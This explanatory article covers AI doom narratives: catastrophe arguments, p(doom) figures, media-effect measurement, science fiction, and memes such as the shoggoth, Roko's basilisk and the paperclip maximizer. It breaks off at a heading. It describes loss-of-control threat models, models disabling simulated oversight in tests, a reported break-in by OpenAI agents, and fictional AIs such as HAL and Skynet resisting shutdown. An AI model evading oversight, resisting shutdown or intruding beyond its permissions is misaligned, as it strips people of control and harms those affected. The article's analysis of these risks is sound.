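# AI doom in memes, media and viral works: how the stories spread and what they change

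## What is an AI doom narrative, and how can its effect be measured?

An AI doom narrative is a story or argument in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. These narratives appear in films, novels, jokes, poems, research papers, month-by-month scenarios and social media posts. The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing.

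For decades, mostly specialists discussed AI doom. That had begun to change by 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The audience grew much larger in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's systems with human values, then wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that the exchange caught the attention of many people outside the field.

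Studying what such works do requires separating their reach (how often a platform showed them or people opened them) from their effect (what changed because people saw them).

### The argument behind the stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for AI catastrophe to two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity.

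Proponents support the first premise by pointing to the talent and money going into the field, and to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each gain speeds up the next. That process could end in superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. But the argument doesn't require superintelligence. Millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

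The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. They train a system against a mathematical target rather than writing its goals line by line, and that target often captures only part of what they intend, as Bengio and colleagues explain. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, but the company wants a product that is accurate and helpful, which only partly overlaps with predicting words. A system that ends up with the wrong goal might conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, because either would let it keep pursuing that goal.

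Loss of control, in their definition, means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine its overseers and tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it can do harm. Control can also be lost more slowly, without any rebellion, if people hand over so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described something close to this to the Los Angeles Times when he spoke of people handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy.

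In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause an irreversible loss of control, although models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. Parts of that assessment were soon out of date. By September the Los Angeles Times was reporting that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company over the summer to solve a problem. That break-in is still far from a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

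Cappelen and colleagues also ask how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop progress, or humanity might ban research into more powerful systems. The systems might have goals that don't threaten humans, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Any one of these four layers of protection is enough, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that all four fail. The result depends heavily on the estimate for each layer. For illustration, if each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. With 80% at each step the result is 41%, and with 20% it is 0.16%.

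Critics often attack the details of a doom story. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could get a lethal virus made, because so many steps have to go right in the right order. His objection weakens that scenario more than the broader argument, which does not depend on a virus. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Her objection is harder to answer, since nobody can run a trial of extinction, but parts of the argument can be tested, such as whether models evade oversight in experiments.

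Some of the disagreement may come from how people picture AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that regarded AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off and one that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge, but experts who were already worried may have read more about AI safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

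### Neighbouring fears, and different endings

Warnings about lost jobs, surveillance, scams and weapons often appear in the same articles as doom narratives, but they differ in who keeps control. When a firm replaces its clerks with software, or a police force uses AI to watch a crowd, the system does what its owner wants and the harm falls on others. In a story about loss of control, the owner is harmed too. Bengio and colleagues use similar categories, classing loss of control as a malfunction, cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and job losses as a systemic risk. Misuse stories can overlap with doom narratives. A story about a terrorist who makes a virus with a chatbot's help is about misuse, but it is also a doom narrative if the virus wipes out humanity.

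The distinction matters for measurement because rising hostility to AI may owe little to doom narratives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for several of these paths, and reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

AI doom stories can end in several ways. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in private life. They don't count loss of control alone as an "existential risk", a term that generally covers human extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Stories of permanent AI rule are still doom narratives, even if everyone survives.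 Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the related notion of existential catastrophe amounts to. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the 2023 statement, told Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that they wrote "extinction" because "existential risk" means different things to different people.

### What a p(doom) of 10% means

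P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term began as researchers' shorthand, and people now also use it as a joke and to signal their views on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. There is also no agreement on which outcomes count or by what date they would have to happen.

Two people who both say 10% can still disagree widely. Hubinger's "over 10%" is the probability that everyone dies within a decade. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is also about 10%, but it covers the period to 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites Ord's figure as a probability of extinction. Ord's own term is existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive with their prospects ruined. If his 10% were spread evenly across the eight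 decades from 2020, it would be about 1.3% per decade, so Hubinger's figure would be more than seven times as high, for a narrower outcome.

A third 10% comes from a panel of 272 experts that MIT researchers convened in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above US$100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify.

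Answers about p(doom) also depend on what the question assumes. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 essay by Isaac King, lists versions of the question that assume someone has already built superintelligence. A person who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, can truthfully answer 50% if the question makes that assumption and 10% if it doesn't. A commenter under the essay imagined two people who agree without knowing it, because one says 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power, and the other says 5%, meaning that humans will probably not die out.

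Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, tried to prevent this sort of confusion in 2023 by giving separate probabilities for different outcomes. He put AI takeover at 22%, the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and an irreversibly spoiled future within the same ten years at 46%. Growiec and Prettner list him at "about 50%". His more recent warning doesn't include a number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

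Even large surveys give no single figure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked the question in four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean for one of the 5% wordings was 16.2%, because a minority of high answers pulled it up. A journalist could honestly report either 5% or 16.2% as the average researcher's view.

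A single percentage doesn't show how much is unknown. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Georgetown research centre CSET, uses the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, the chance of a star is one in three. Depending on the unseen sides, it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. All three figures are sensible answers to questions that sound alike. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

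### Memes, frames and salience

Ideas lose most of this detail once they start to circulate. A meme is a short, copyable image, phrase or joke that people pass on and alter, and "what's your p(doom)?" is short enough to be one.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text puts forward, such as danger, progress or competition. Imagine that engineers test a new AI model before its release, that the model finds a way out of the closed network they put it in, and that they stop it. A newspaper could print either of these invented headlines:

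- *AI breaks out of closed network in company test*
- *Safety test catches AI flaw before release*

Both headlines are accurate. If people who read the danger headline come away more worried than people who read the progress headline, the difference is a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by which aspect the text emphasised. People also framed Hubinger's post in competing ways. Axios reports that it was widely described as either a communications gaffe or fear marketing by a company a few weeks from selling shares to the public.

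Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people think important. Two weeks of headlines, half alarming and half reassuring, might leave people no more or less afraid of AI but still move it up the list of things they want the government to deal with. Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, and it doesn't always follow from belief. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults, and 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that reports the poll at second hand. That result measures belief, but it doesn't show whether those people care about AI more than about the rent.

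### From a view to an action

A work that changes something in the world usually does so in several steps, and measuring each step requires a different kind of data.

| Step | What happens | Data that bear on it | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | A platform, cinema or shop puts the work in front of someone | View counts, ticket and book sales | How many separate people there were, and whether they looked |
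| Attention | The person watches or reads | Watch time, share of viewers who finish | Whether they believed any of it |
| Belief | The person's estimate of the danger changes | Experiments that show the work to a random half of the participants | Whether the change lasts |
| Salience | AI moves up the person's list of concerns | Polls that ask people to name or rank important problems | Which work, if any, moved it |
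| Action | The person votes, donates, protests or changes job | Donation records, letters to legislators, votes, job moves | Whether they would have done it anyway |

Surveying a work's own audience is a risky way to measure its effect on beliefs, because audiences are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The two surveys were worded somewhat differently and took place two years apart, but these differences seem too small to explain such a large gap. Such an event may affect the people who attend differently from how it would affect people who would never have come.

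A work can also matter without a mass audience. One senator or laboratory head who takes a story seriously may do more about it than a million viewers, and a national poll would not detect the change.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a video about AI doom collects 10 million views. Some people watch twice, and some viewers are children or live abroad, so say that it reaches 6 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. Suppose too that it is very persuasive, and raises the share of its viewers who think AI will probably destroy humanity by 5 percentage points. That makes 300,000 people who change their answer. For national opinion the sum is

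6 million ÷ 265 million × 5 points ≈ 0.11 points.

A poll of 1,770 people has a margin of error of about 2.3 points in either direction, some twenty times the 0.11-point shift to be detected. Measuring a change requires one survey before the video and another after it, and their combined errors raise the margin on the difference to about 3.3 points. Shrinking that margin to 0.11 would take roughly 1.5 million respondents in each survey. Alternatively, about thirty such videos would have to appear between the two polls, each with a separate audience, and then nobody could tell from the polls which videos had changed opinion.

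A flat poll after a viral video is therefore no evidence that the video failed, and a rising poll doesn't show that it succeeded, because other news that month also affects the result. View counts are even less informative, since a video with 10 million views could have caused a shift of 5 points, no shift, or a backlash. A fairly cheap experiment, with about 1,600 people watching the video and another 1,600 watching something unrelated, would detect a 5-point shift roughly four times in five. But the participants watch because a researcher asked them to, and most of them might have scrolled past the video on their phones.

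## How far does the fear of AI come from science fiction?

Stories about artificial servants are much older than the computer. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, starts its history with Homer's *Iliad*, in which loyal golden maidens attend the god Hephaestus. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the model for stories in which the creation turns on its maker, although her creature is made of flesh rather than machinery.

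### How the machines turn on people

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are factory workers made of synthetic flesh, and its plot is a slave revolt. A scientist alters some of the robots to be more like people, they come to resent serving, and they kill every human but one.

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, reports a fault that the astronauts can't find. They suspect that HAL has made a mistake and discuss disconnecting it. HAL finds out and kills four of the five crew, telling the survivor that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year adds that HAL acted this way because its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew conflicted with its task of reporting accurately.

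In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a computer network that runs America's defences. It becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with robots. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it attacks in response.

Researchers argue that a system that has learned the wrong goal could resist shutdown to keep pursuing it, whether or not it is conscious or resents people. HAL comes closest to this, because it kills to protect a task that people gave it. Skynet also resists being switched off, but the films tie its attack to the moment it becomes self-aware. *R.U.R.* has the least in common with the argument, since its robots rebel against their work.

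The rebellion plot has survived partly because it suits the film business. The Royal Society says that stories need conflict and that studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes. Films also need characters that actors can physically play, which favours robots over software. Other countries tell different stories about intelligent machines. In Japan the best-known one is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly blue robot cat.

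### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported on an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The respondents came from a panel that the market research firm GfK manages for the BBC. The survey tested eight statements about what AI might do, four hopes and a matching fear for each. For example, it paired the wish for stronger weapons with the fear that machines would become stronger than their owners.

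The 85% who had heard of AI first described it in their own words. For each statement, they then said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, whether it made them feel concerned or excited, how likely they thought it was to come true, and whether it would affect them in their lifetime. In a final set of questions, 62% said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. On the ten-point scales, Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

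| Statement, in brief | Type | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | Hope | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | Hope | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | Hope | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | Hope | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
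| Obsolescence: we rely too much on machines, which replace people | Fear | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to other people's | Fear | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | Fear | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | Fear | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Six of the eight drew more concern than excitement, including two of the hopes (smarter weapons and the perfect friend). Only Ease and Immortality drew more excitement than concern.

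Uprising, the statement closest to a doom narrative, worried 45% of respondents, fewer than the two statements about machines replacing human work and companionship. It was also mildly worded, describing computers becoming more powerful than people but not killing them, so the people it worried did not all fear extinction. Only about one in five respondents expected an uprising to affect them in their lifetime.

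The survey provides little evidence about where these fears came from. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider 14 too few to support a conclusion. People may also have got their image of a robot from a film without naming it. More men than women had heard of Uprising (48% against 39%). One explanation Cave and colleagues offer is that science fiction has mostly targeted teenage boys.

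### How many people learned about AI from films

Before chatbots, films were one of the main ways people came across AI. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Respondents could name several sources of what they knew about AI, and 40% named films or TV shows, close to the figures for social media (45%) and television reports (42%) and far above the 13% who had learned from using AI products. One American said "It ALWAYS ends badly" in science fiction, and was surprised that developers had not taken the hint.

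Kelley and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a survey by the firm Blumberg, 58% of Americans said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines the three sources, so it doesn't show how much came from films.

These 2019 figures are out of date, because many people have formed an impression of AI by using it since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The figures also measure exposure rather than fear. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, the share of respondents who expressed worry when describing their feelings about AI ranged from 9% in India to 33% in Canada. Different films might explain some of that gap, but so might differences in income or the tendency of Indian survey panelists to give socially desirable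 answers.

### The argument that fiction misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has complained for two decades about people who bring up films. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his name for the mistake of treating fiction as evidence to a talk he gave in 2003. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he writes that more than half the time when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

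His first objection is that storytellers choose events because they are interesting to watch. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending would make a poor film, but it may be more likely than a war that human heroes win.

Storytellers also have to choose a single outcome, whereas a forecaster can put 30% on one and 45% on another. They then add details, each of which makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Yudkowsky argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding which possibilities deserve attention. Asking "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips that work. He describes the world of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", meaning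 one so specific that its starting odds are about one in 2 to the power of 100. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone would need about 98 bits before the scenario was worth discussing.

Yudkowsky's last point is about memory. Some people cite *The Terminator* as though it were a historical precedent in which building a very smart AI led to nuclear war, even though they don't believe it happened. Yudkowsky admits that he once did something similar, defending the intelligence of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that he was fictional.

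Even if fear of AI comes from science fiction, that doesn't make AI safe. If films aren't evidence that AI is dangerous, they aren't evidence that it's safe either, and a warning's resemblance to a film plot doesn't count against it.

The Royal Society was more worried that fiction's emphasis on humanoid robots can distract from existing problems such as biased decisions and lost privacy. Its report also argues that false fears can lead to excessive regulation or keep useful technology out of use. Part of this case rested on the judgement that much of what the stories depict was decades if not centuries away, which seemed reasonable to many people in 2018. That judgement is harder to defend since AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company in the summer of 2026, but the point about neglected problems doesn't depend on it.

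### The argument that films make the danger look unreal

Films could also make people less afraid. Someone who hears that AI might take over, and recognises the plot of *The Terminator*, may think the warning is as far-fetched as time travel. In his essay, Yudkowsky similarly worries that starting from *The Matrix* creates an atmosphere of entertainment, in which it is hard to picture people taking the matter seriously and trying to do something about it. Films also attach implausible details to the idea, such as muscular robots with guns, so a listener can reject those details and believe she has rejected the argument.

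An experiment could test whether films add to the fear of AI or make the danger look like fantasy. Researchers would show a random half of the participants a clip from *The Terminator*, give everyone the same factual warning about loss of control, and then ask how likely they think the danger is. Those who saw the clip should give higher estimates if films add to fear, and lower ones if films make the danger look like fantasy. The researchers would also need to look at the spread of the answers, because a clip that frightened some viewers and amused others could leave the average unchanged.

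In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) used a national online survey in the United States to test how text and pictures affect support for AI. They report that people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box, a source of dangers that escape control. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or no picture. The pictures did not change opinion on their own, but the combination of text and picture did. Support was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, alongside the Pandora's box text.

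That result counts somewhat against the fantasy account, since a picture of Skynet beside a warning did not lead people to dismiss the warning. But the study measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, not belief about extinction, and a person can dislike AI and still think a takeover absurd. A still picture is also much weaker exposure than a two-hour film.

### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

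The most detailed study of viewing habits found little connection between them and attitudes toward AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or an AI takeover. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a fictional AI, but no more likely to describe AI as an out-of-control danger.

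About six months later, the same team interviewed 1,205 of these people again. How often someone watched science fiction did not, by itself, predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. But among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, heavier viewing was linked to a shift against AI, while among people who closely followed technology news, it was linked to a shift in favour. Together with a third combination, of talking about technology and following news about it, these patterns accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes.

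Even the connections that Brewer and colleagues did find are correlations. Interviewing people twice let the study account for their initial views, but respondents chose what they watched, and people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ in other ways. The weak result also doesn't show that films have no effect. The question covered science fiction in general, which includes *Star Trek* and its heroic android Data as well as *The Terminator*. Six months is also a short time to look for the effect of films that many respondents had known since childhood.

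*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a 2026 Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the general public is complex and depends heavily on context. Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India about science fiction films and AI. A single survey of this kind can't show whether the films changed anyone's mind, and responses from students at one university are weak evidence about the wider public.

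Timing also limits how much films can explain. By 2016 most people in the CBS News survey had seen at least one of the AI films, and *The Terminator* was more than thirty years old. Yet extinction from AI did not reach a mass audience as a serious topic until September 2026. Films may well have shaped what people pictured when they heard the warnings that month, but they can't explain why so many people started listening then.

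## How do memes, jokes, games and poems about AI doom spread?

Films showed the public robots that rebel, but AI researchers and their online followers came up with a different image, a many-eyed monster holding a small smiley-face mask. It first appeared as a crude drawing made in Microsoft Paint.

### The shoggoth

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a novella that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are shapeless creatures that an ancient alien race bred as slaves, and they eventually rebelled. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths. The first had the label "GPT-3", an OpenAI language model. The second looked the same but wore a mask, and had the label "GPT-3 + RLHF".

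RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage in training a chatbot. A model that has only learned to predict the next word can imitate almost any kind of writing, from a medical textbook to a death threat. People therefore rate its answers, and the company adjusts the model to give more of the answers they prefer. The drawing expresses the worry that, because raters judge only what the model writes, its polite answers may reveal little about what is going on inside it. Tetraspace used Lovecraft's monsters to suggest an intelligence that works completely differently from a human one.

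The drawing's first audience was small. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, records how other people then altered it in its entry *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. A peer-reviewed 2024 study by Goujon and Ricci, also titled *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, adds some details missing from that entry.

| Date | Who posted it | What was new | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | Tetraspace | The original drawing | 70,800 views and 621 likes in just over two months |
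| 14 January 2023 | repligate, also known as Janus | A speech bubble in which the masked creature credits its behaviour to its creators | 19,700 views and 216 likes in just over a month |
| 26 January 2023 | Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger | Colour, and a long essay | No figure |
| 5 February 2023 | anthrupad | A detailed monster with a label for each stage of training | Over 400 likes in just over a month |
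| 22 February 2023 | Elon Musk | An AI-generated monster with a chatbot's stock reply written across it | 72,000 likes before he deleted it |
| Early March 2023 | Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board | A thread that used anthrupad's drawing to explain how companies train chatbots | Nearly 700,000 views |

Musk's post got about 116 times as many likes as the original, although the idea was much the same. The size of his following probably explains most of the difference.

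Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts from X, formerly Twitter, that linked shoggoths with AI between February 2014 and January 2024. The earliest had little to do with danger. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, a program that filled photographs with eyes and animal parts, and a Reddit user asked of one image whether the program had created a shoggoth. Posts remained rare until February 2023, then rose steeply before declining. During this decline, on 30 May 2023, a New York Times article brought the meme to new readers, but it interrupted the decline only briefly. The count misses posts that shared the picture without using the word "shoggoth".

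Goujon and Ricci argue that people used the shoggoth in two ways. Some used it to show that they belonged to a community that followed AI research, and bought the stickers, mugs and soft toys. The New York Times article opens with one of them, an AI executive in San Francisco who had a shoggoth sticker on his laptop and called the shoggoth "the most important meme in A.I." Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* reprints the passage. Other people, such as Toner, used the shoggoth to teach. The two uses reinforced each other, because a strange sticker made outsiders ask what it meant.

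It was unclear how seriously to take the shoggoth meme. Under its Know Your Meme entry, a commenter called jimrandomh wrote that most people would assume the picture was facetious, but that it was an "entirely unironic" attempt to describe AI systems, and that humanity was not on track to survive. That comment had 18 upvotes, while another with 30 read the meme as a complaint that chatbots were too restricted to be fun. People who disliked the warnings about AI also used the monster. An account promoting faster AI development asked, "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" Another variant, "Shoggoth GF", made the monster a manipulative girlfriend and had nothing to do with extinction.

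The mask in the drawing also implies a face behind it, so a viewer may conclude that a chatbot has a hidden self with its own wishes. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert describes a March 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong in which one user asked whether there was any real identity underneath, or only a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute anything, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Whatever does the acting might still have no goals. Training could be hiding a stable agent, selecting one character from the many that the model can imitate, or building a character where there was no single self before. Only the first closely fits the picture of a monster in disguise, and even then the picture doesn't show how the monster would gain power over anyone.

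The shoggoth meme has outlasted the technical point it began with. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, photographed shoggoth stickers at a party during a major AI conference in December 2025. He thinks the shoggoth now stands less for RLHF than for how little people understand the models.

### P(doom) as a badge

"What's your p(doom)?" is even easier to pass on than a drawing, because anyone can answer it with a number. Liron Shapira asks guests the question on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, and jokingly writes it with a trademark sign. In a 2026 episode he asked two laid-off Hollywood producers, neither a technical expert, and then his own producer. One guest expected that people would die but that AI wouldn't wipe out humanity.

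Someone's answer to "What's your p(doom)?" shows roughly which camp they belong to. It also starts an argument, since a person who says 5% and a person who says 50% will each want to know the other's reasons. The number doesn't specify which outcome counts as doom or by what date, though people who use the term often may fill in those details themselves.

According to Axios, a 10% estimate of AI doom inside an AI laboratory can be a way of expressing enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with a 10% chance that a plane will crash, a risk almost nobody would accept. The newcomers who became alarmed in September 2026 may not have misunderstood the estimate, because a researcher who is very unsure and says 10% is still putting the chance at one in ten. Insiders may have got used to it.

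### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* sets out the reasoning. Suppose that a future superintelligence wants the best for humanity. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it has a reason to make people in the past work harder to create it. It can't send them a threat, but if they can predict that it will punish anyone who knew about the risks from AI and didn't give all their spare money to the cause, the prediction works as a threat. Someone who has never thought of this can't be influenced by it, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. Reading the argument would therefore put the reader in danger. A "basilisk", named after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, is information that harms whoever learns it.

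Most commenters rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change what people did earlier, so torturing them would waste resources. Roko relied on unusual theories of decision-making, in which an agent can have reason to carry out such a threat if someone has predicted its choice accurately enough. Yudkowsky, who had invented one of these theories, replied that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

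He nevertheless called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought the argument was correct, but had feared that somebody might find a version that worked, and saw no benefit in exposing people to it. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given one person terrible nightmares.

The ban drew attention to the post. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user waitingforgodel announced a website that would show LessWrong posts as moderators deleted them. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, and wrote that LessWrong's members believed the danger was real. Members couldn't correct this on LessWrong because the subject was still banned there. According to RationalWiki's entry *Roko's basilisk*, people first called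 it "the Forbidden Post", a LessWrong user came up with the present name in early 2011, and Google searches for it took off only in late 2012. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it and the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

The retellings reversed Roko's conclusion. He argued that nobody should build such an AI, because it would threaten people. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, traces how RationalWiki came to describe the argument as a way to get people to donate to AI projects, without giving an example of anyone using it that way. Other sites then repeated the claim. Business Insider told readers that they had better help the robots or be killed by them. This version is simpler and more frightening than the original and gives readers something to do, which helps explain why it spread further.

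The case is a popular example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes it better known, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, and said that a large Reddit forum had automatically removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's angry public reply may have mattered more than the deletion. Four years also passed between the ban and the article in Slate, which suggests other causes. The story is about a thought that endangers anyone who has it, so it works much like a chain letter, and people might have enjoyed passing it on even without a ban.

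### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) uses paperclips to warn against assuming that a superintelligence would want what people want. It might want to serve humanity, or it might have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. If programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it could turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and people would be both in the way and made of material it could use.

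The paperclip example illustrates what is now called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom wanted to expose people's habit of picturing intelligent machines as very clever mathematics nerds. But the example can be misread as a story about a stationery company whose AI obeys a request for paperclips too literally. Yudkowsky told Wired in 2017 that nobody expected a paperclip factory to have the most advanced AI. In his version, the developers lose control of which goal the system is learning, and it ends up with a goal that happens to be best met by tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. LessWrong has since renamed its entry on the idea "Squiggle Maximizer", a less misleading name that is much harder to remember.

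Most retellings also leave out that Bostrom's paper, the source of the best-known image of AI doom, recommended building superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people developed it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

For years the idea spread mainly through text and talks. According to Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a link to LessWrong's article gathered more than 460 points on a Reddit programming forum in October 2010, and a TED talk by Bostrom appeared on YouTube in April 2015. On 9 October 2017, Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game. He had started it to teach himself the programming language JavaScript, and it took him nine months instead of the weekend he expected.

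### What the player does

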